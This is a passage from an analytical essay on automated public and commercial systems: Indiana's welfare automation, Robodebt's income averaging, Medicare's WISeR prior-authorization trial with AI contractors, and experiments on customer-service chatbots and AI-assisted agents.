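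Four years after Indiana abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 percent lower than in the others.

This is strong evidence that the new system reduced enrolment, because the counties without it went through the same recession under the same state government. But the study can't separate the effect of the software from that of the other changes that came with it, including poorly trained call-centre staff and the loss of caseworkers. Some of the people who left may have been ineligible, since fighting fraud was one of the state's aims. Ineligibility can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because ineligible people would tend to be better off, and the people who dropped out at renewal were poorer.

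### How averaging creates a debt

People in Indiana had to prove again that they qualified for help, and Australians under Robodebt had to prove that they didn't owe the government money.

The scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Centrelink, the welfare agency, pays benefits that depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records officials used showed income for the whole year. An automated process spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported, and turned the difference into a debt.

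In this simplified example with invented numbers, a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight. A recipient can earn up to A$150 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and then loses 50 cents of it for each further dollar earned. Dan has no work for the first half of the year, reports this correctly, and receives the full benefit. He then finds a job and stops claiming.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
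|---|---|---|
| Dan's real earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit he received | A$600 | None |
| Correct benefit | A$600 | None |
| Benefit according to the average | A$175 | A$175, which he never claimed |

Dan owes Centrelink nothing, but using the average makes it look as if he was overpaid by A$425 in each of the first 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,525. The automated check made a similar mistake when it treated Nadia's bonus as a regular wage.

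Averaging doesn't always produce a debt. If someone earns A$1,000 every fortnight, the average is correct. If a cleaner on benefits all year earns nothing one fortnight and A$300 the next, she should lose A$75 in benefits every second fortnight, but her average of A$150 implies she should lose nothing. Large false debts arise when someone moves between benefits and well-paid work, because the average assigns part of their wages to months when they earned nothing. Students are especially exposed to these debts. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by a researcher who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, points out that the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

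The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in its July 2023 report that income averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law. Centrelink had used averaging before, so the legal problem was relying on it alone. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that the agency had to be satisfied that it had overpaid someone in a particular fortnight, which an annual total can't establish.

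The scheme left recipients to fill this gap in the evidence. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, people often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself. Dan needs to show that he earned nothing for half a year, which no payslip can do. He needs either a letter from his employer giving his starting date or a bank statement for every month without wages. If the employer has closed, or his bank charges a fee for old statements, he may be unable to prove his account of his earnings, even though it is true.

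The department could have settled Dan's case with one request to his employer. Leaving the task to him saved the department that work. The department also gained whenever someone paid a false debt instead of disputing it, because a dollar recovered from Dan looks the same in the budget as a dollar someone really owed.

Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about income averaging in 2017 and could hardly believe at the time that the department was doing it, he told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*). The Robodebt scheme had already attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from APRA, Australia's banking regulator. Whiteford credits activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid lawyers with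 eventually getting a remedy for the victims. The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in The Conversation's *Department of Human Services*.

### What Medicare pays its AI contractors for

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. In its traditional form, the government pays doctors' bills directly and rarely requires prior authorization, an insurer's approval before treatment. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year trial of prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers services such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Six technology companies review the requests,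 and CMS encourages them to use AI. Software may approve a request, but a clinician has to review every denial.

CMS has serious reasons for trying this. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors earn more by doing more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on services of little value in 2022. Unnecessary operations also harm patients. An earlier Medicare program required prior authorization for repeated ambulance trips, and its evaluators found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. CMS also hopes AI will make approval faster. A Massachusetts insurer that tried an automated tool for hip and knee procedures reported that the tool could process 88 percent of requests immediately.

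The terms of payment are in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), which the agency last updated in May 2026. CMS pays a contractor nothing for approving a request. For a denial that stands, it pays

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid when patients in the area received the service. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare's ordinary contractors were denying as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the contractor's score. With a benchmark of $1,000, a discount of 3 percent and a good score, the contractor earns $242.50 for a denial. With the worst score, it earns $218.25.

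The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained records of the program by suing CMS, objects that a bad score reduces a contractor's pay too little. A contractor with the worst score can make up the difference with only about 11 percent more paid denials. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the agency can also withhold payment or remove a contractor for poor performance.

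CMS also designed the payments to discourage wrongful denials. A contractor gets at most one payment for the same patient, doctor and service within 120 days, however often it denies the request, and it must pay for each further review itself. If the doctor resubmits within that time and wins approval, the contractor gets nothing. If an appeal succeeds after CMS has paid, CMS takes the money back.

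These rules work only when somebody contests the denial. Suppose a contractor wrongly denies ten requests and earns $242.50 for each denial that stands. If doctors get all ten reversed, it earns nothing and has paid for the extra reviews. If they get four reversed and drop the other six, it earns $1,455. The contractor gains when doctors give up, just as the firm in Dukes and Zhu's model of refunds profits when customers stop at the first level. This incentive doesn't prove that any contractor acts on it, but it is a reason for CMS to track how many doctors give up.

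### Delay, appeals and doctors' work

The contractors face some measure or rule for most of the costs they can impose, but few of these affect their pay much:

| Cost to doctors and patients | What CMS requires or plans | Effect on the contractor's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A decision typically within three days, or two in urgent cases | Part of the quality score |
| Wrong decisions | Regular audits against Medicare's coverage rules | Part of the quality score |
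| Repeated requests | No limit on resubmissions | No payment if a timely resubmission succeeds |
| Appeals | Medicare's usual appeal rights | CMS withholds or takes back the payment if the appeal succeeds |
| Doctors' and patients' effort | A planned survey on ease, clarity and speed | Apparently none so far |

CMS originally intended the survey to affect the quality score. In its later summary of the payment terms, CMS mentions only accuracy and timeliness, and says other measures may count in future. A contractor that demands an unnecessary document from every doctor therefore loses little as long as it answers on time.

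The three-day limit applies to each request separately. Suppose a doctor's office requests approval for an injection and is denied on the third day because records are missing. The office takes a week to find the records and resubmit. The same thing happens twice more before the contractor approves the fourth request, again on the third day. The contractor has made all four decisions on time, but the patient has waited 33 days, 12 of them for the contractor's decisions.

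A doctor can also treat the patient without prior authorization and then bill Medicare, which spares the patient a wait but puts the doctor at risk of not being paid. Medicare holds the payment while the contractor reviews the case, and denies the claim if the doctor doesn't send the medical records within 45 days.

The program should become less work for doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and get at least 90 percent of them approved, because they no longer have to request approval. CMS told contractors to name the first exempt doctors for July 2026. A doctor who performs one of these procedures only a few times a year can't reach ten requests, however well she follows the rules.

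### The first months of the trial

CMS soon found problems with four of the six contractors. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters CMS sent them from January to March 2026. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Arizona's had sent no decision letters. Doctors in Washington complained of blank or incomplete letters that left them guessing what the contractor wanted. Ohio's contractor missed an extended deadline for opening its website for requests. Until a contractor's website opened, doctors had to go through Medicare's regular contractors, which CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warned could take more than 72 hours.

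The New Jersey and Arizona companies replied that they had fixed most of the problems, and the Arizona company blamed a hurried start. The letters don't show whether any patient went without necessary care. The most detailed figures on delay come from an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association. The hospitals reported that procedures once completed in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to be approved. Hospitals have an interest in the outcome and the sample is small, but the reported wait is much longer than three days. Backlogs could explain it, as could repeated requests that the contractor answered on time.

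In Texas, contractors initially approved 62 percent of requests, and 84 percent after human review. AASM, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, took these figures from EFF's lawsuit, which cites an analysis by *The Washington Post*. The burden on doctors depends on when the human review took place. If the contractor's own clinicians approved the extra 22 percent of requests before any denial, doctors only had to wait longer. If the approvals followed resubmissions, doctors' staff did the work twice. The lawsuit compares the Texas figures with a 92 percent approval rate in Medicare's private plans, but WISeR covers services that CMS selected as prone to waste, so a lower rate isn't surprising.

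Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota used electronic health records from the first half of 2026 to measure the trial's effect on treatment. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), patients in the six states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services than expected from trends elsewhere. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

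The comparison with other states makes it likely that WISeR caused the drop. It can't show whether patients missed useful treatment or avoided useless treatment, as the lead author, Hannah Neprash, acknowledges. It also doesn't show what AI contributed, since doctors might have ordered fewer injections under any new approval rule. Only audits and successful challenges make the contractors' pay depend on whether the treatment they refused was useful. If a patient who is refused an injection has an operation instead, the contractor still earns a share of the money that Medicare supposedly saved.

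### Why a high overturn rate is not an error rate

More than half of people on Medicare are in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the coverage. These insurers use prior authorization far more than traditional Medicare does, and many use AI for it. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, covers the six largest insurers in 2025. They typically decided a standard request in about a day, although the rules allowed 14 days. KFF thinks AI and electronic forms probably contributed to this speed, so automation may well have shortened patients' waits somewhat.

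Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, according to *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, the American Hospital Association's summary of KFF research. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. For 2025, KFF reports that 67 percent of appeals against standard denials succeeded, but insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received.

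Of every 1,000 denials in 2024, about 115 led to an appeal, and insurers reversed 93 of those, or about four out of five. Nobody tested the other 885. Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from about 9 percent, if those 885 were all correct, to about 98 percent, if they were all wrong.

The people who appeal are also not a random sample. Doctors are likely to appeal when they have a good case, which would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate. But some patients with excellent cases are too ill to appeal, or their doctor lacks the staff to do it. We can't tell from the overturn rate alone which of these matters more.

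A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong, either. As KFF notes, the original request may have lacked a document that arrived with the appeal. The insurer could then have been right on the evidence it had, though a call to the doctor might have made the appeal unnecessary. Medicare Advantage insurers may also have a reason to give in, because any appeal they reject automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers look harder at their denials first. In Medicaid plans and the individual insurance market, which have no such automatic review, fewer than half of appeals succeeded in 2025.

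The overturn rate still matters when it is extreme. According to the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general found that insurers reversed 95 percent of appealed denials for admission to skilled nursing facilities. A rate that high means appealing is worthwhile for nearly everyone who does it, and gives regulators good reason to examine the denials nobody appealed.

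The change from 81 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in 2025 probably shouldn't count as a trend. The 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers, while the 2025 figure covers only standard requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by each insurer's membership. The two years' denial rates, 7.7 and 12 percent, are hard to compare for the same reasons. Insurers that require approval for more services tend to deny a smaller share of requests, so weighting by members instead of requests can raise the average denial rate.

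To find the error rate, someone has to check a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, against the coverage rules. CMS already audits the WISeR contractors' decisions. If its samples of denials are random, doctors could learn far more from the published results than from an overturn rate. The Medicare Advantage figures don't separate requests reviewed with AI's help from the rest, so they can't show whether AI makes wrongful denials more or less common.

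### Comparing the three records

| | Indiana | Robodebt | WISeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials wanted | Lower costs, less fraud and easier access | Money back, with little staff time | Less spending on unnecessary care |
| Work that moved | Resending documents and finding unexplained mistakes | Proving what one earned in each fortnight years ago | Justifying treatment in advance, sometimes repeatedly |
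| Who took it on | Applicants and recipients | Current and former recipients | Doctors' staff, while patients wait |
| Who noticed | Recipients, then the state | Recipients, researchers, journalists and lawyers | Doctors, hospitals and CMS |
| Best-supported causal claim | The system reduced enrolment | Averaging created false debts | The trial reduced the use of targeted services |

The burden of proof moved furthest in Australia. Centrelink was supposed to prove that a debt existed, but the scheme left people to disprove it. Indiana's recipients had always had to document their eligibility, but they lost the caseworkers who used to help them. Doctors must supply more proof under WISeR, though the burden was already theirs. They have always had to meet Medicare's coverage rules, but WISeR requires them to show this for every case it covers, rather than only for the occasional claim Medicare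 checks.

In all three areas (welfare, debts and medical claims), missing paperwork counts against the person who was supposed to send it. The recipient loses the benefit, the debt stands, or Medicare denies the claim. Each outcome also looks like success in the accounts, as a smaller caseload, a recovered debt or an avoided expense, so officials couldn't tell from the numbers they wanted to improve that something had gone wrong.

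People who dealt with the systems warned of problems, and officials responded at very different speeds. CMS wrote to its contractors within about five weeks of the start, helped by complaints from doctors and by rules that set dates and deadlines. Indiana took 15 months to stop its rollout. Australia's government kept its system running for almost three years after the criticism became intense. Doctors and hospitals are better organized than benefit recipients and deal with many cases at once, so they can recognize a pattern that looks like bad luck to a single recipient.

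The three cases also offer different kinds of causal evidence. Indiana has the best evidence of effects on a whole population, because the rollout created a comparison group and tax records show who lost out. Anyone with Dan's payslips can redo the sum and see that Robodebt's averaging creates false debts, so proving this doesn't require a comparison group. Estimating how many hours people spent disputing such debts, or how many paid money they didn't owe, does require evidence about the people themselves. WISeR has a comparison group but only six months of published results, and no measure of whether patients are better or worse off.

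The Indiana and Australian cases can't show what modern AI does, and researchers can't yet separate the effects of the AI in WISeR from those of the approval rule. CMS could measure the AI's effects by sending a random share of requests to clinicians without a recommendation from the software, then comparing delays, denials and resubmissions with those for the other requests.

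## Experiments with chatbots that stand in front of human staff

Random assignment is easier to arrange in customer service than in Medicare. Researchers have used it to study how people choose between a chatbot and a person, and what AI does for the staff who take over when a chatbot fails. Their results are easier to interpret if we first work out when users save time by having a chatbot answer every contact before a person does.

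### When a bot-first service saves time

Suppose the bot takes b minutes and solves a share p of cases. Solving a problem through a human takes h minutes, including the queue. Everyone spends b minutes with the bot, and the share it can't help, 1 − p, then spends another h minutes on the human route. The average time is

b + (1 − p)h

Without the bot, everyone would spend h minutes, so the bot saves users time only if p is greater than b/h. With b = 4 and h = 16, it has to solve more than 25 percent of cases.

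The provider saves staff time if the bot solves any cases at all. If it solves 20 percent, staff handle a fifth fewer cases, but the average user spends 16.8 minutes instead of 16. The containment rate can hide this extra time because it also counts people who give up. If a tenth of the people the bot can't help give up, containment is 28 percent, and a manager who mistakes that figure for the share of cases the bot solves will conclude that it saves users time.

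A great deal depends on what happens to the human queue. In this table, times are in minutes, the bot takes four minutes and solves 20 percent of cases, and a conversation with an employee takes six minutes once the queue is over:

| | Queue | Human route, h | Threshold, b/h | Average time | Time if the bot fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | 10 | 16 | – | 16 | – |
| Bot, with staff cuts that keep the queue the same | 10 | 16 | 25% | 16.8 | 20 |
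| Bot, with deeper staff cuts | 34 | 40 | 10% | 36 | 44 |
| Bot, with as many staff as before | 6 | 12 | 33% | 13.6 | 16 |

With the deeper cuts, the bot saves people four minutes compared with going straight into the queue. A provider could truthfully advertise this saving, even though its users now spend more than twice as long as they did before it introduced the bot. The bot hasn't improved, but its threshold fell because the queue got worse.

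If the provider keeps all its staff, even this weak bot saves the average user 2.4 minutes, and nobody it fails to help is worse off than before. The six-minute queue comes from a standard formula for a single employee with random arrivals and conversations of varying length. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the bot would take the easy cases and leave staff with longer conversations. Each user could finish sooner, in 12 minutes, by skipping the bot, but if everybody did that, the queue would return to ten minutes.

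An average gain can hide losses for people with hard cases. Suppose half of users have easy problems, of which the bot solves 90 percent, and half have hard ones, of which it solves 10 percent. With b = 4 and h = 16, the average user takes 12 minutes, four fewer than without the bot. Users with easy problems take 5.6 minutes on average, but those with hard problems take 18.4, which is 2.4 more than without the bot. People often know whether their problem is easy or hard. Someone whose benefit stopped because of a misread bonus can guess that a chatbot won't fix it, and a visible link to a human, which some laws guarantee, lets her skip the bot.

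The formula also assumes that the handover takes no time. If she needs three minutes to explain her problem again to the employee, the threshold becomes (b + 3)/(h + 3) and rises from 25 to 37 percent.

A provider can avoid most of these losses by letting people join the human queue when they arrive and talk to the bot while they wait. With a ten-minute queue, people the bot can help leave after four minutes. Everyone else finishes in 16 minutes, the same as without the bot, provided the employee can read what they have already written. The bot then saves time for both users and staff as long as it can help some of the people who contact the provider.

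### How people choose between a bot and a person

*Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) begins with a survey of 400 people about a recent customer-service contact. Between 77 and 79 percent of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24 to 33 percent of people who dealt with a live agent. But chatbots resolved only 34 to 42 percent of requests, while live agents resolved 79 to 87 percent. At those success rates, spending four minutes with a chatbot first saves time on average if going straight to a live agent would take more than about 10 to 12 minutes. The figures rely on respondents' memories, the two groups may have had different problems, and today's chatbots can probably resolve more requests.

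The researchers then ran experiments in which people's choices affected how long they had to wait. In the main experiment, each participant made 33 choices between two ways of getting a simulated request resolved. They could wait in line for a server who always succeeded, or start immediately with a server who might fail, in which case they had to wait in line for another server. Participants knew the waits and the chance of failure. The computer then picked three of their choices at random, and they had to sit through those in real time before collecting their pay, which averaged $6.65 for about 18 minutes. Choosing the slower option made them finish later but didn't increase their pay.

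In a typical choice, the single-stage option took 40 seconds. The two-stage option took 20 seconds if the initial server succeeded and 60 if it failed. With a 50 percent chance of success, both options averaged 40 seconds. With a 75 percent chance, the two-stage option averaged 30 seconds, so anyone minimizing expected time should have chosen it. In a separate group, all the times were twice as long.

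Kagan and colleagues used three versions of the task to find out why people might avoid the two-stage option:

| Version | What participants saw | What could put them off |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, no uncertainty | Two unnamed options, one of which always had two stages | The transfer |
| No labels | Two unnamed options, one of which might need a second stage | The transfer and the risk |
| Labels | A "live agent" and a "chatbot", with the same times and odds | The transfer, the risk and the bot |

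The analysis covered the 597 of 771 recruits who passed checks of their understanding and consistency. In each set of 11 choices, a participant who minimized expected time would have picked the two-stage option 5.5 times, counting a tie as half. In the version without labels or uncertainty, participants picked it 4.47 times when waits were short and 4.32 times when they were long, so they were willing to lose time just to avoid a transfer. Adding uncertainty made them avoid the two-stage option significantly more. Across all versions, between 30% and 90% of participants chose the two-stage option when it was faster.

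Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance gatekeeper aversion. It appeared even when nothing on the screen mentioned a chatbot. Naming the chatbot lowered uptake by at most ten percentage points, an effect that was undetectable when waits were short and barely statistically significant when they were long.

They also tested for algorithm aversion, a dislike of dealing with software as such, by making the bot and human options identical except for the label and pictures. Of 113 people who had tried both, 56 chose the human for a further interaction. In another test, both options had a 50 percent chance of failing and leading to a second stage, and 49 of 100 people chose the one that began with a human. Participants seemed to mind the chance that a bot would send them on to someone else, not dealing with a bot that performed as well as a person.

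Participants chose the bot less often when the human service was more realistic. Uptake of the bot fell by 7 percentage points when research assistants played the agent in a real live chat. It fell by almost 10 points when participants had to hold down a button while the supposed human served them but still pressed keys to answer the bot. Kagan and colleagues interpret both results as algorithm aversion. That is plausible for the live chat, but in the button version some people may have found holding a button easier than answering prompts.

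### Longer waits and better information

Doubling all the times made participants choose the two-stage option less often, by 4.4 percentage points on average, which moved them further from the choices that would have saved time. If they had ignored the average times only because a few seconds hardly mattered, longer waits should have made them choose more carefully.

Telling people the average total time for each option largely reversed this. It raised chatbot uptake by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long but had no significant effect when they were short. Participants already had all the numbers needed to calculate these averages, so much of their reluctance when waits were long probably came from not calculating them.

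A bot that admitted when it had no solution also attracted more users than one that always suggested something, whether or not the suggestion would work. This held only when waits were short.

The researchers used these choices to estimate how many customers of a simulated service would try its bot, and how many staff the service would need to keep its promised waits. Staffing costs fell by 11.5 to 14.7 percent if customers whom the bot failed to help waited 10 percent less than those who had gone directly to the human queue. Combining this shorter wait with honest answers and stated average times saved up to 19.7 percent. The savings were greatest at moderate waits. When the human queue was very long, customers already used the bot to avoid it, so none of these improvements made much difference. A provider with very long waits for human staff could therefore have high chatbot use and little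 reason to improve the bot.

The published version, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, warns that firms that ignore this behaviour can choose the wrong technology and staffing levels and raise their costs. A provider that bases its staffing on expected time will overestimate how many people want to start with the bot.

### Whether avoiding a bot is a mistake

Minimizing average time can be a poor rule for someone with one problem and a deadline, though it is sensible for someone who faces the same small choice many times, because the good and bad outcomes even out. Suppose a bot takes four minutes and solves half of cases, and the human route always takes 16 minutes. Starting with the bot takes 12 minutes on average, but half the time it takes 20. A nurse with an 18-minute break is sure to finish if she goes straight to a human but has only an even chance if she starts with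 the bot, so she is right to choose the human even though that route is slower on average.

The choices people made when nothing was uncertain are harder to defend. Participants gave up a few seconds to avoid a transfer that required no new explanation and couldn't go wrong. They may have carried over a habit from real services, where a transfer often means telling the story again. Participants who had used chatbots before the experiment chose the two-stage option more often than those who hadn't, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the comparison is inconclusive, because people with good experiences are more likely to keep using chatbots.

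In a real dispute, people also don't know how likely the bot is to solve their problem. They may know that it solves half of all requests, but they can't infer much from this about whether it can correct a wage record or reverse a refusal. They can reasonably suspect the provider's motives as well. Kagan and colleagues cite experiments by Castelo and colleagues in which customers disliked service bots because they saw them as a way to cut costs at customers' expense. This suspicion is sometimes correct, since a firm with tiered service can profit when people give up at the first level.

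Some of the avoidance in the experiments looks like a mistake, especially the part that disappeared when people saw the average times. In disputes, going straight to a human is more often reasonable, because the bot is less likely to help and a failed attempt can do more damage. A provider that thinks its users are wrong about the bot could show them the bot's success rate for their kind of problem and the current wait for a person. If they still prefer the person, a lack of information no longer explains their choice well.

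Paid online tasks suit this research because they let researchers hold waits and odds constant while changing only a label, which is almost impossible in a working service. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in a dispute. The largest average time saving was about 10 seconds, or 20 when times were doubled, and nothing as serious as a participant's rent depended on the outcome. The researchers also excluded more than a fifth of recruits for failing checks. Excluding them makes the choices easier to interpret, but some users of real services are also confused, and they may have the most trouble with a bot.

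Every simulated request eventually succeeded, so the experiments can't show how many people a failed bot causes to give up.

### AI that helps the human agent

Two large field experiments have tested AI that suggests replies to human agents. They offer evidence about what happens once a customer reaches a person, but they can't show what a bot-first service does to users, because neither randomized whether customers had to go through a bot first.

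Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas studied a subscription meal-delivery company. The experiment lasted a year and involved 138 human agents, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. The company gave them access to the AI at different times during 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that the agents' experience, speed and workload didn't predict when they got access, as one would expect if the timing was effectively random. The data cover 256,934 conversations. The tool predates ChatGPT, so a current one might perform quite differently.

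With the AI, agents replied 22 percent faster and sent more messages, which showed more empathy and contained more information and solutions. New agents benefited most. The researchers also scored the sentiment of each customer's last message on a scale with a maximum of 2. The AI raised this score by about 0.45 points, or by 0.28 to 0.46 points under other estimation methods. This is good evidence that customers ended the chat in a better mood, but a typical last message is "Thank you", which people also write before they find out that their problem hasn't been solved.

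The AI helped less with repeat complaints. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because of problems at a new fulfilment centre. The AI helped the agent find the cause, and the agent offered credits, but the customer replied that this was "not a solution". Agents with AI gave more information in such chats but hardly any more solutions. The Harvard summary says sentiment barely improved for repeat complaints, but that claim is stronger than the estimates support. They imply a gain of about 0.26 points, compared with 0.41 for people cancelling a subscription, though the figure for repeat complaints is imprecise.

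The larger gain for cancellations also needs some care, because sentiment scores don't show whether people who asked to cancel could do so quickly. In one chat, the AI prompted the agent to offer a low-fat plan to someone who was leaving for dietary reasons. That may have been just what the customer wanted, but for someone who has already decided to leave, a counter-offer is one more message to answer.

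Some customers reached an agent only after a chatbot had failed to understand them. If an agent using AI then replied very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot, and their sentiment became more negative. Slower replies were associated with better sentiment. The researchers suggest that companies could deliberately delay the AI's suggestions in these conversations. This would improve the sentiment score by making people who had already lost time to a bot wait longer. The company also didn't randomize the delays, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence on the AI itself. It would be better to tell customers clearly that a person has taken over, and to have that person mention something specific from the failed chat.

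### Whether customers have to come back

Repeat contacts show better than sentiment whether the service solved the problem. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured repeat contacts in an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform. Customers first meet a chatbot that looks up their orders and offers a fixed set of solutions. If it can't resolve the problem, they can move to a human agent in the same chat window. Alibaba randomly gave some of these agents an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution, which the agent could use, change or ignore.

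On average, agents using the assistant identified problems sooner and finished chats faster, and customers gave higher ratings. Customers also did less of the work, sending shorter messages and fewer pictures. The share who returned with the same problem within three days didn't change significantly. Of these experiments, this one gives the clearest result in favour of automation.

Faster chats save customers time overall unless repeat contacts rise a lot. Suppose the average chat falls from ten minutes to eight, and one customer in five has to come back after each chat. Including repeat chats, the average time per problem falls from 12.5 minutes to 10. The share who come back would have to rise to 36 percent to cancel the saving.

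Counting repeat contacts only within three days may miss some unresolved problems. A customer who learns that her refund will take five days won't complain until the sixth, and one who gives up never appears as a repeat contact. The measure of agent speed also excludes the time customers spent with the chatbot before reaching an agent, which matters to them.

Some customers also had worse results than the average indicates. When the agents with the highest earlier ratings used the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers returned within three days. Agents at Taobao handle several chats at once, and these top agents spent longer away from each conversation and replied more slowly in its later stages. More of their customers also made contact again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a way of working that already served customers well. They advise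 firms to consider agents' skill when introducing such tools, and to give top agents feedback on how their results change.

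## Surveys and interviews with people who use automated services

Researchers have to ask people to learn, for example, that a customer's son sorted out her refund, because Taobao's records of repeat contacts can't show this. *Experiencing Social Exclusion and Distrust* (Palukka, Koski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Finn on social assistance who withdraws cash before going out for a hamburger, so that the bank statements the benefits agency demands will show only a cash withdrawal and not the restaurant's name.

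Interviews can also reveal help from other people and the fear of making a mistake. In *The Hidden Costs of Digital Self-Service*, Rydén and de Andrade (2023) describe a Brazilian who had used the social security agency's app for a claimant and didn't know whether their own error had caused the problem with her registration. The agency's log would probably show everything as the claimant's activity. Other people never appear in the records at all. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of US food aid in which 27 percent of people who probably qualified but didn't take part named stigma as a barrier.

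People's own accounts are less reliable about how long a task took and what caused a decision. Few people remember how long they spent on a form months ago, and a claimant who is refused can't easily tell whether software or a clerk decided the claim.

### A scale for user burden

Suh, Shahriaree and colleagues (2016), in *User Burden Scale*, tried to measure the negative effects of software on its users with a questionnaire. It has 20 statements, which people rate from 0 to 4, so the total can range from 0 to 80. To test it, the researchers asked 375 people to rate one system they still used and one they had abandoned:

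| Dimension | Example of a statement, paraphrased | Average score, still in use | Average score, abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of use (4 statements) | It takes too long to do what I want | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Physical (3) | Using it too much is uncomfortable | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Time and social (4) | I spend too much time using it | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Mental and emotional (4) | It shows me too much at once | 1.4 | 2.4 |
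| Privacy (3) | I worry about what it shares | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Financial (2) | It is too expensive | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Total (20) | | 11.2 | 15.4 |

*Supporting Long-Term Health Monitoring by Reducing User Burden and Enhancing User Benefit* (Suh, 2019) describes how the six dimensions of user burden were developed. The team started with eight, interviewed 12 people about 24 systems, and then used 274 online responses to see which statements tended to get similar answers. Time and social burdens grouped together, as did mental and emotional burdens, leaving six dimensions. People who gave a system a high burden score also tended to report a heavier workload on an established NASA questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.51.

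The scale fits Facebook and Netflix, which many participants chose to rate, better than it fits a benefits office. Its time questions are about overuse, which explains why systems still in use score worse on them. It has no questions about waiting for a decision, sending the same document twice or losing pay. If Nadia gave the chatbot a 3 on all four difficulty statements and a 0 on everything else, her total would be 12, barely above the average for systems people are happy enough to keep using. But her average difficulty score of 3 would put the chatbot among the worst 5 percent of systems in Suh's data on that dimension. A provider that uses the scale should therefore publish the score for each dimension.

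The comparison with abandoned systems is also hard to apply to public services, which people often can't leave. Participants rated systems after abandoning them, so some may have judged a system more harshly because they had already given up on it. Suh had not yet tested whether a high score predicts that someone will abandon a system.

### Extra work for AI users in Kenya and Nigeria

Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, asked about AI tools in particular. "Alignment debt" is their name for the burden on users when an AI system doesn't fit their language, internet connection or circumstances. They analysed answers from 282 people in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, most of whom used ChatGPT. One question asked what challenges or concerns people had with AI tools, and respondents could tick several answers. The researchers sorted ten of the possible answers into four kinds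 of debt:

| Kind of debt | Extra work for the user | Problems people ticked | Share with this debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | Rephrasing, or avoiding a dialect | Misunderstands my accent or language (29%); lacks cultural awareness (21%); biased, judgmental or rude (8.5%) | 52% |
| Infrastructural | Waiting, retrying, paying for data | Needs a stronger signal (29%); slow to load (16%) | 43% |
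| Epistemic | Checking whether answers are true | Doesn't give sources or reasoning (19%); wrong answers (9%); misinformation (9%) | 34% |
| Interaction | Learning to write prompts, restoring lost context | I struggle with prompting or being understood (13%) | 14% |

The shares for single problems cover all 411 respondents, while those in the last column cover the 385 whose answers Oyemike and colleagues could score. They report that all 385 had at least one kind of debt, but this follows from scoring only people who had ticked at least one of the ten problems. A better figure is 94 percent (385 of 411), and even that is probably high because the question invited people to name a concern.

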